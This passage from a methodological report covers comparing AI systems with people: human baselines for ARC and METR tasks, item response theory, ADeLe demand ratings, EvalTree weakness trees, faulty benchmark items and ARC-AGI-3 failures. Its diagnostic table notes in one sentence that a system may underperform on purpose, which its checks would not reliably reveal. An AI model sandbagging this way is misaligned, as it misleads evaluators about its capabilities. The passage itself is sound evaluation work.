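A task that four people in five would fail therefore has a better than even chance of getting into the benchmark. The 100% is good evidence that the tasks are solvable, but the 60% is the figure to use for a typical person. At launch the best AI score was about 4%, well below both figures. But a system that scored 80% would be well ahead of the average participant and still 20 points short of the 100%. ARC Prize faced a similar choice with ARC-AGI-3 and replaced the second-best player with the median player as its standard for efficient play, as its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*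 explains.

Even the human average depends on how researchers calculate it. Chollet and colleagues report that, on the tasks they kept, people solved 66% of the grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are grouped by task. A system at 70% would score above the first average but below the second. Evaluators who publish a baseline should therefore state which tasks it covers and how they averaged the results.

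The size of the gap also depends on which tasks are chosen. ARC Prize dropped tasks that too few people or simple brute-force programs had solved, and designed new ones around the weaknesses of AI reasoning systems. This is a sensible way to find a weakness, but it exaggerates how far the systems were behind people in reasoning generally. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) makes the same criticism of benchmarks whose makers filter out questions that the best models of the day can answer.

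### METR's human task times

Kwa, West and their co-authors work mostly at METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. They measured how long people took on their tasks as well as whether they succeeded, and did not try to make the tasks as hard as possible for AI. METR uses the human times to calculate a system's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

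The 2025 study used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, at tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR employees did the shortest tasks, which take seconds. For the longer ones, METR hired skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by very slow attempts than an ordinary average. If one person takes one hour and another takes nine, the geometric mean is three hours and the ordinary average is five.

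Of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, 286 succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues used only those to estimate how long the tasks take people. They discarded the failures because many seemed to have causes that would not apply to an AI system, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme also made it worthwhile to guess or give up early and move on to a task with better expected earnings. But some people probably failed because the task was long and hard. Leaving out their attempts makes the task look shorter than it is, which underestimates the ability of an AI system that completes it.

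If METR counted human failures, the human time horizon would be about 1.5 hours, although people could spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing AI with these imperfect human success rates is still better than expecting the same success rate on tasks of every length, since people also fail more often on long ones. Nobody can settle this from the existing data because the effect of the pay scheme is unknown, so METR would have to repeat some of the long tasks with people who had a good reason to persist.

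Familiarity with the work made an even larger difference. METR gave a few real problems from its own code to the code's maintainers and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The success rates of AI agents were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Describing a comparison group only as "experts" omits their familiarity with the work, which can change the result tenfold.

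Human data are scarcest for the longest tasks. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had measured human times for only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Time is an obvious obstacle, since five full attempts at each of the 31 tasks would take at least 1,240 hours, about half the total for the 2025 study. Yet METR most needs these tasks to compare the strongest systems with people, and it warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

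### How baselines go wrong

Many problems in measuring human performance come from how much effort people make. *H-ARC* (2024) measured how workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, did on the first version of the ARC puzzles. It cautions that the average reflects internet workers at a given rate of pay, and that paying only for correct answers might have changed it. But paying by results can also discourage people from persisting with hard puzzles. In the ARC-AGI-2 sessions, people who spent a long time on a hard puzzle had less time to earn $5 on easier ones. The researchers also counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked briefly at a puzzle and moved on would lower the human average.

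Unlike algorithms, people also get tired when they repeat a task many times, as Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. An evaluator can shorten the sessions, or vary the order of the tasks from person to person so that the same ones don't always come last.

The sample may be unusual in ways that are hard to correct for. Most of METR's contractors had attended elite universities, and only 70% of the people who registered for the ARC-AGI-2 tests turned up. Claims about adults in general require a sample recruited for that purpose, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

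Unequal tools and resources can distort the comparison in either direction. People could use AI tools on one group of METR's tasks, each with an eight-hour limit, so their scores may overstate what people can do alone. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on the first ARC benchmark in late 2024, above the usual human baseline, but at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task. ARC Prize puts the cost of its human testers at $17 per task. Readers need the cost to interpret o3's score, because the score shows what the system could do with enormous resources.

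Practice can give people an advantage over AI systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the model has to answer without any examples. If people have had three practice questions, the system should also see those questions and their answers.

Readers can spot such problems only if the evaluator reports the details. Cowley and colleagues complain that studies may not say how many people took part or how expert they were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends reporting both, along with how developers recruited people, what resources those people had, and how the human test differed from the AI test. It also recommends that developers without a human baseline explain why and provide another point of comparison, such as expert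 judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports with this standard and found that they gave many of the recommended details inconsistently.

### Why identical conditions may be unfair

Giving everyone the same test can still put one side at a disadvantage. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives an example from infant research. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that the floating surprises them. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew. Firestone calls this underlying knowledge *competence* and argues that researchers should place comparable constraints on people and machines before concluding that one of them lacks it.

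One way to measure people and machines on the same task is to give the machine the limits people have. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network mistake one object for another. Many researchers took this as proof that networks process images very differently from people. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks after the image had passed through a model of the human retina. These changes were visible, and when they made the networks mistake a cat for a dog, people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.

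Researchers can also test people under limits similar to those of machines. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people who can describe the patterns however they like don't make this mistake. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a few of the same labels to choose from, people picked the networks' labels more often than chance would predict.

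A fair comparison sometimes requires testing people and networks on different materials. Ullman and colleagues found that people recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. The accuracy of networks declined gradually. But Ullman and colleagues had chosen the pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose pieces by testing the network instead, its accuracy also dropped sharply. Firestone accepts that people and networks still relied on different parts of the picture, but considers this a smaller difference than the original one.

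A difference that remains after such adjustments is better evidence of a real gap. Firestone's example is a study by Kim and colleagues, in which nine networks did little better than guessing when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. People find this task trivial, and the networks had the same two answers to choose from as people did. Kim and colleagues attributed the failure to a basic limitation of networks that pass information in only one direction, without feedback. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, reported that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks of this kind, so the lack of it may not explain why the networks failed.

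Firestone's advice partly conflicts with DeepMind's rule of identical conditions. Completely identical conditions are impossible anyway, if only because language models receive text as tokens. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the test until the system passes will never find a gap. A reasonable compromise is to give the system the same test as people first, then change one constraint that could plausibly explain its failure, and publish both results. The evaluator should make similar allowances for people. If they fail because they misunderstand the instructions, for example, the baseline is too low, and a system that beats it may still have a gap.

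## Estimating ability levels from individual test items

After people and the system have taken the same tests, evaluators usually average the results for each benchmark, but an average can hide which ability was missing. Suppose a test has 50 questions that need a lot of chemistry and little logic, and 50 that need the reverse. If one system answers only the chemistry questions correctly and another only the logic questions, both score 50%. An evaluator who knows what each question requires can use the individual answers to tell the two systems apart.

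Test questions vary in difficulty and often require several abilities at once, so the evaluator needs a rule that relates ability and difficulty to the chance of a right answer.

### Item response theory

Psychologists use *item response theory* for this. It places the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty on the same scale, and the chance of success depends on the distance between them:

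P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. The number a sets how quickly success becomes less likely as items get harder. If an item needs only one ability, d is its demand level, the amount of that ability it requires. When θ equals d, the chance of success is 50%.

A system with θ = 3.2 and a = 2 has about a 92% chance of success on an item at demand level 2, 60% at level 3 and 17% at level 4. If a were 0.5, the chances at levels 2 and 4 would be 65% and 40%, and the system's level would be much less useful for predicting which items it will get right.

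On a multiple-choice test, a system can succeed without the ability. Analysts allow for this with a third number, c, the chance of a correct guess:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

With four answer options, the guessing parameter c is 0.25, and the same system's chance of a correct answer at level 4 rises from 17% to 38%. An evaluator who ignored guessing would overestimate its ability.

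Evaluators can also use the formula to choose items. If they already know a and d, and guessing is impossible, each item contributes a²P(1 − P) to the precision of the estimate, and the standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total. For our system, 100 items at level 3 give a standard error of about 0.10. The system gets nearly all level 1 items right, so 100 of those give a standard error of about 0.46. An easy benchmark may therefore fail to detect a gap of half a level, even with many questions.

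Analysts traditionally estimate test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together, using results from many test-takers. One test-taker's results aren't enough, because a wrong answer could mean that the item is hard or that the test-taker is weak. If most others answered the item correctly, weakness is the more likely explanation.

### How ADeLe assigns demands and abilities

This works for people because human abilities change slowly. But AI developers release new models every few months, so an item's estimated difficulty depends on which models the analyst included. The usual method also can't predict success on an item that nobody has tried. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by rating each item's demands from its content. Its collection of rated items is called ADeLe, for "annotated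 demand levels". *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

The method starts with 18 rubrics, or rating guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is (*atypicality*) and how long a competent person would need to complete it (*volume*), both of which can make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example items per level. A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

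It is safer to treat the levels as steps in a rubric than as statements about how rare an ability is, because the 2025 paper's own example is hard to reconcile with how the levels are defined. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues base level *l* on a sample of 10 to the power *l* people having a better than 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. At level 2, about three in a hundred people would succeed on average. The 2025 paper suggests that a classic false-belief puzzle may be at level 4 for modelling minds. That would imply that only about one person in 3,300 can solve it, although most children can by the time they start school.

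OpenAI's GPT-4o then used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. The battery has the same biases as its sources. About a third of the items come from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, according to the task list in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

Zhou and colleagues gave the items to 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five of Meta's Llama models, and four small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They analysed one scale at a time, because 18 scales with six levels each have about 100 trillion combinations of demands, too many to write items for. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, for example, they kept only items rated 3 for logic and no higher than 3 on any other scale. This excludes an item that also needs level 5 chemistry, because a model might fail it for lack of chemistry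 knowledge.

Zhou and colleagues calculated the success rate at each level and fitted a curve like the one in item response theory. A model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, the filter left 3,785 items, on which the model averaged 62%, and its ability came out at 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level 5 items 500 times would reduce the average to below 40% but leave the ability unchanged.

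The estimates are less reliable at the top of the scale. The fit includes an invented data point, 0% success at level 20, which has as much weight as all the real points combined. Estimated abilities above 5, which some models have, depend heavily on this point because the battery has no separate levels in that range. An evaluator testing a current frontier model would need harder items and an extended rubric, which Zhou and colleagues also recommend.

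Larger models had more knowledge, while models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics and identifying relevant information. Reasoning models also did better at modelling minds, but only about 300 items tested this. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every scale.

An ADeLe profile gives only the system's levels. To find a capability gap, the evaluator also has to test people on the same rated items and fit their curve in the same way. If the estimated level for logic were 3.5 for adults and 3.2 for the system, the evaluator would then check whether the difference of 0.3 exceeds the error in both estimates.

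### What benchmarks really require

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its makers intended (its construct validity). A good test of logic has items ranging from low to high demands for logic (Zhou and colleagues call this *sensitivity*) and demands little else (*specificity*). Many of the 20 benchmarks lacked sensitivity or specificity.

The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also require considerable ability on every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A low score is therefore poor evidence of weak logic. The items in TimeQA, TempReason and TimeDial, which test reasoning about time, covered too narrow a range of difficulty to separate a slightly weak model from a very weak one. Most benchmarks did not require spatial reasoning or modelling minds, so a model could have a serious gap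 in either without losing many points.

Differences in benchmark difficulty may also explain some of the disagreement over whether language models can reason. According to Microsoft's research summary *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

Benchmark makers sometimes increase difficulty without requiring any more ability. If they put ten easy sums in one question and give credit only when all ten are right, a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The volume scale is meant to detect this. Without it, an evaluator might conclude that the system is bad at arithmetic, when in fact it only makes occasional slips over a long task. Those slips could still be a serious weakness, but the remedy would be different.

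### Predicting success on new items

If the demand levels capture what makes items hard, they should predict which new items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forecaster for each of the 15 models to estimate the model's chance of success on an item from the item's 19 numbers. Each forecaster was a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

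The researchers compared the forecaster based on demand levels with two others that used the wording of the question. One was also a random forest, but its input was an average of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success directly from the text. Fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model whose success it had to predict, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the forecaster based on demand levels, once the ratings existed.

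The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the model got right than to one it got wrong. A forecaster that can't tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The number in brackets in the table is the calibration error, which is roughly the average difference between the predicted chance and the actual success rate. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate models.

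| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the forecaster using demand levels ranked items no better than the fine-tuned model, but its probabilities were more accurate. It had a clear advantage on new benchmarks, where the forecaster using word embeddings did slightly worse than chance. The embedding forecaster had probably learned which topics went with success in the training benchmarks, and those associations did not hold in the new ones.

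The method's advantage on new benchmarks was much smaller for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1. Its AUROC for predicting o1's success fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, almost the same as the fine-tuned Llama's 0.704. For GPT-4o, the method scored 0.826 on new benchmarks and Llama scored 0.740. Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to a shortage of very hard items and to the small overlap in demands between many benchmarks. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody can be sure that the method predicts reasoning models' success well on unfamiliar work until someone tests it with harder items.

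Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure appears to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B. AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions. The difference matters because a forecaster that always predicted success for GPT-4o would be right on 71% of the items.

A further experiment used only atypicality, volume and unguessability, none of which is a cognitive ability. The AUROC was still 0.742 on familiar tasks, so much of what makes benchmark items predictable seems to come from how people wrote them. On new benchmarks, the AUROC dropped to 0.644, well below the 0.747 for all 19 scales. The other scales therefore add information that carries over to unfamiliar material.

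### Items that need several abilities

ADeLe's filter does not completely separate the abilities that an item requires. An item rated 4 for both logic and natural science passes the filter for both scales, so a model that fails it only because of weak logic will also appear weaker in science. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on how strongly the demands correlate in the battery. Two pairs of scales correlated above 0.8, and both included the scale for forming concepts, learning and abstraction.

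The evaluator also needs a way to combine several demands into one prediction. Suppose an item needs logic at level 3, natural science at level 3 and verbal comprehension at level 2, and our system has an ability of 3.2 on each scale, with a = 2. Taken separately, its chances of meeting the three demands are 60%, 60% and 92%. One way to combine them is to multiply:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ ≈ 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.92 ≈ 0.33

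Another is to let the weakest ability decide:

P = min(P₁, P₂, P₃) ≈ 0.60

Multiplying the chances is correct if every ability is necessary and failures are independent, so that meeting the demand for logic doesn't change the chance of meeting the demand for science. Taking the minimum is correct if a system that meets the demand it is least likely to meet always meets the others too. When success on one demand makes success on the others more likely, the true chance is between the two figures, here 33% and 60%.

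Multiplying the chances makes the prediction depend on how many scales the evaluator uses. If the evaluator splits logic into two scales that measure nearly the same thing, the predicted chance drops from 33% to 20%, though the item has not changed. With all 18 scales, a system with a 92% chance on each would have only a 22% chance overall. Taking the minimum avoids this, but it gives the same prediction for an item that is very demanding in one respect as for an item that is equally demanding in ten.

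Both rules also assume that a strong ability can't make up for a weak one, which is often false. Zhou and colleagues give the example of recognising a person by face or voice. If the picture is blurred, good hearing may be enough. For an item like this, the average of the chances, or even the highest of them, may be more accurate.

Zhou and colleagues tried a formula that includes several of these rules as special cases:

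S = [(p₁ʳ + p₂ʳ + … + p₁₉ʳ) / 19]^(1/r)

S is the predicted chance of success. The first 18 values of p are the chances of success on the separate scales, calculated with a = 1, and the last is the chance of a correct guess. When r is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average of these values. As r approaches 0, it gives their geometric mean, which is the nineteenth root of their product and so ranks items in the same order as the product does. As r becomes very negative, the result approaches the smallest value of p.

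The average AUROC was 0.738 for the geometric mean, 0.757 for r = 0.25 and 0.741 for the ordinary average. These differences are small, and the results include no value of r near the minimum, so they can't show whether multiplying or taking the weakest ability is better. The formula also treats guessing as one more requirement, so the geometric mean, strictly applied, would predict zero success on any question that can't be guessed, however able the model. This may be one reason its predictions for o1 were off by about 31 percentage points. Adding guessing separately, as the formula with c does, would make more sense.

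The evaluator can calculate both the product and the minimum. If they are close, the choice between them hardly matters. If they are far apart, the item is a poor basis for diagnosing any single ability, and items that are demanding in only one respect would be better. For prediction alone, a trained forecaster is better when enough results are available, because it can learn from the data how the demands combine.

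### Finding weaknesses without a fixed list

A fixed set of scales can miss a weakness that its designers didn't anticipate, or describe it too broadly. Knowing that a model is weak at quantitative reasoning is of limited use to its developer if the model fails mainly at trigonometry. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a tree of skills from the benchmark itself. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, it showed that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that required using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

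The tree takes four steps to build.

1. A language model reads each question with its solution and writes a short phrase describing the skill it needs.
2. Another model turns each phrase into an embedding, so that similar skills have similar numbers.
3. A clustering program divides the questions into between two and ten groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way, until no useful division remains.
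4. Starting from the individual questions, a language model summarises the skills in each group, then the skills in the groups above, up to the whole benchmark.

The user then chooses an accuracy threshold, and the program checks each branch from the top down with a *binomial test*, which calculates how likely a model with true accuracy at the threshold would be to get so few answers right. With a threshold of 60% and a branch of 20 questions, a model exactly at the threshold would get eight or fewer right 5.7% of the time, and seven or fewer 2.1% of the time. At the usual 5% cut-off, the branch therefore counts as a weakness if the model gets seven or fewer right.

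The program reports a branch only if the model is also significantly below the threshold on every sub-branch with at least 20 questions. Otherwise it moves down to the sub-branches. For example, if a model is poor at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, its weakness may be abstract algebra, and reporting "algebra" would obscure that.

The program runs many of these tests without correcting for their number. If 100 branches were exactly at the threshold, chance alone could make about five of them look weak. Zeng and colleagues leave it to users to account for this by choosing a suitable threshold. Anyone who plans to act on a reported weakness should first check it with new questions.

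Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two other methods. TextDiff gives a language model samples of questions that the tested model got right and wrong, and prompts it to describe how the two groups differ. QualEval sorts questions into a fixed number of skills without a hierarchy. Each method identified weaknesses from one part of a benchmark, and Zeng and colleagues then evaluated the tested models on matching questions from the rest. They measured accuracy on MATH and, on a set of 10,000 real user requests, how often one model's answer was preferred to another's. On both benchmarks, the tested models did worst on the weaknesses that EvalTree identified.

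A method can report weaknesses on which a model's accuracy is low and still miss others. To test how well methods find all of a model's weaknesses, Zeng and colleagues simulated results for a hypothetical model with ten known weaknesses. At most list lengths, EvalTree recovered these weaknesses better than TextDiff or QualEval did at their best. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much in language-model use with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about eight times as much with QualEval. Models also improved more when trained on data aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found than when trained on general data.

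One apparent weakness came from a fault in the evaluation. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In a branch about sensitive and ethical communication, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. GPT-4 lost votes for refusing, so its lower ranking is not evidence that it communicated badly.

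EvalTree also doesn't separate lack of skill from difficulty. The trigonometry questions in MATH may be harder than the combinations questions, in which case people would do worse on them too. An evaluator could check this by rating the questions in both branches with ADeLe's rubrics or by giving them to people. Without such a check, a weak branch is a useful lead but does not meet the definition of a capability gap. Like the factor analyses, the tree can cover only the skills that the benchmark tests.

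### Can a language model rate the items?

Both methods use language models to describe the items that test language models, which may seem circular. In ADeLe, GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models tested. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the rubrics to select smaller sets of test items, also takes its ratings from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o misjudges what makes an item hard, the error will affect every profile that relies on its ratings.

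Zhou and colleagues compared its ratings with those of five people on a sample of items. They measured agreement among the five people using an index that is 1 when raters give identical scores and around 0 when they agree no more than they would by guessing. The index ranged from 0.70, which is conventionally acceptable, to 0.91 across the 18 scales, with an average of 0.83. If random ratings would be spread evenly over the six levels, 0.83 means that individual ratings of an item typically differ from their average by about 0.7 of a level. The five people then reached a consensus rating using the Delphi method, a structured process of discussion.

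GPT-4o's average agreement with the consensus was 0.86. The 2025 paper calls this figure the same index in one place and a rank correlation in another. A rank correlation measures only whether two raters put the items in the same order. If GPT-4o rated every item one level too high, the rank correlation would still be perfect, but every estimated ability would be about one level too high. This constant error would affect a comparison with people less, because it would raise the estimated human level by about the same amount.

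GPT-4o might also rate items in a way that suits models like itself. The demand levels predicted GPT-4o's successes better than those of any other model, but so did both rival forecasters, which did not use its ratings. This result is therefore not good evidence of such bias.

The predictions on new benchmarks are stronger evidence against the objection, because random ratings could not have produced them. The content of the rubrics also mattered. With the formula that combines separate chances, ratings based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals, reached an average AUROC of at most 0.700, compared with 0.757 for ADeLe's scales. Still, good predictions do not prove that each scale is named correctly. If GPT-4o's ratings for logic partly reflected how hard a question looked in general, they would predict failure well but mislead an evaluator about its cause. Six of the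 19 numbers predicted success almost as well as the full set, with an AUROC of 0.742 on new benchmarks, so prediction alone gives little reason to trust the finer distinctions.

The ratings are likely to be least reliable for the hardest items, since GPT-4o may not recognise what a problem requires if it can't solve it. They may also miss things that are easy for people but hard for models, such as counting the letters in a word. An evaluator who relies on automatic ratings should have specialists rate a sample of the hardest items and look closely at any item the system fails despite its low ratings.

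## Checking that a gap is real and finding its cause

AI systems sometimes fail items that most people find easy, for reasons unrelated to the ability the evaluator wants to measure. The answer key may be wrong, or the software around the model may delete its reasoning halfway through a task. Before reporting a capability gap, the evaluator should check the possible causes, starting with faulty items, because later checks are pointless if the test is bad.

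| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | Specialists review the items the system failed and a sample of those it passed | The gap shrinks once they correct the errors |
| Input format | Present the same problems in another form, such as images instead of text | The system's score changes far more than people's scores do |
| Elicitation or harness | Keep the items and format, and change the prompt, time, memory or tools | The score rises with settings that contain no hints about the test |
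| Wrong ability blamed | Do one step of the task for the system, or test each ability separately | The system succeeds when it no longer needs the other ability |
| Missing ability | Write new items in several formats that demand little else | People succeed and the system still fails under the best settings |

Each comparison should change only one thing and include several runs. A system may underperform on purpose, and these comparisons would not reliably reveal it.

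### Faulty items

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems. In each one, a model writes code to fix a fault in a real program, and automatic tests decide whether the fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed and reported that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model could lose many points without being weak at programming.

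OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes the flawed tests more misleading. If a test accepts only the original fix, a model that remembers it will pass, while a model that works out a different correct fix will fail, even though it may be the better programmer. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in September.

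In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of advanced mathematics, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Errors probably survive longer in very hard problems because so few people can check them.

OpenAI's audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, where unfair tests are most likely to turn up. Correcting those problems alone can raise scores but not lower them. Some tests may accept wrong answers, and an evaluator will miss those tests without also reviewing problems that the system passed.

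Checking that people can solve the items is simpler when the items are meant to be easy for people. ARC Prize did this for ARC-AGI-3. AI systems' low scores on it have since prompted arguments about nearly every other cause in the table.

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks and how it scores the answers

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, 25 public and 110 private. Each game shows a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, and nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player therefore has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what the goal is, and plan how to reach it. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

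ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level without having seen the game before, a rule much like the one for ARC-AGI-2. It also ran programs that chose actions at random, to make sure that they would rarely succeed by luck.

The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the system took:

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the system's number of actions and h is the human baseline, the median number among the people who completed the level. Thinking is free. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The cap prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. (The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives 115%.)

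Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system that completes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people scores

0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 10%

A system that completes only the first two levels, with about 40% more actions than people, also scores 10%. One of these systems explores wastefully and the other gets stuck early, so the evaluator has to look at each level to see what went wrong.

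ARC Prize saves money by stopping a run when the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since finishing the level after that point would earn less than 4%. But a system that learned slowly and then played well would also miss the later levels, which count for more.

A typical person would not score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, because the human baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to complete it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the scoring formula makes a figure well below 100% likely, because people who give up halfway miss the levels that count most.

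AI scores rose quickly during 2026. The Decoder first reported the best launch score in March as 0.37%, and ARC Prize's April revision put the best score at 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and on 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The squared formula makes this progress look more sudden than it is, because a system that halves its number of actions quadruples its score, until it approaches the human baseline.

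Small open models are still far behind. An agent called Sarbloh scored 16.53 on hidden games, its developer reports in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026). The competition limits entrants to one graphics processor and nine hours without internet access.

### What went wrong in 160 replays

The best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's private games (0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7), and those scores didn't show what the models were doing wrong. To find out, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of public games and the models' written reasoning. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and had a person check the findings.

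In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not how it helped to win. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one key rotated a container, and by step 6 it had observed another key applying paint. It never combined the two actions to reproduce the target pattern.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 interpreted ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout. Recalling similar games can help a player, but here the models used their actions to test rules that did not apply.

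Completing a level can be poor evidence that a model understands the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required the player to push shapes and match them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models scored similarly low but failed in different ways. Opus tended to commit early to a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 recognised the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

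GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that prompted it for more explicit descriptions. The model may have played differently in the runs that counted. The replays also can't show whether the model or the test setup caused a mistake. For instance, a model that forgets its theories between moves may look as though it can't settle on one.

### Changing the input format

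People see the ARC-AGI-3 grid as a picture, but OpenAI gave it to the models as text in its tests. Banwait compared the two formats in October 2026, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of the game ls20. When the model received the grid as a table of whole numbers, it took 200–300 actions and failed. When it received an image, it needed only 12–24 actions, close to the human baseline of about 10.

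The difference is large, but Banwait ran the model only once in each format, on one introductory level. A random player wins this level only about once in 355 attempts, but a second run of the same model could still turn out quite differently. A better test would run several models in both formats on many levels and repeat each run.

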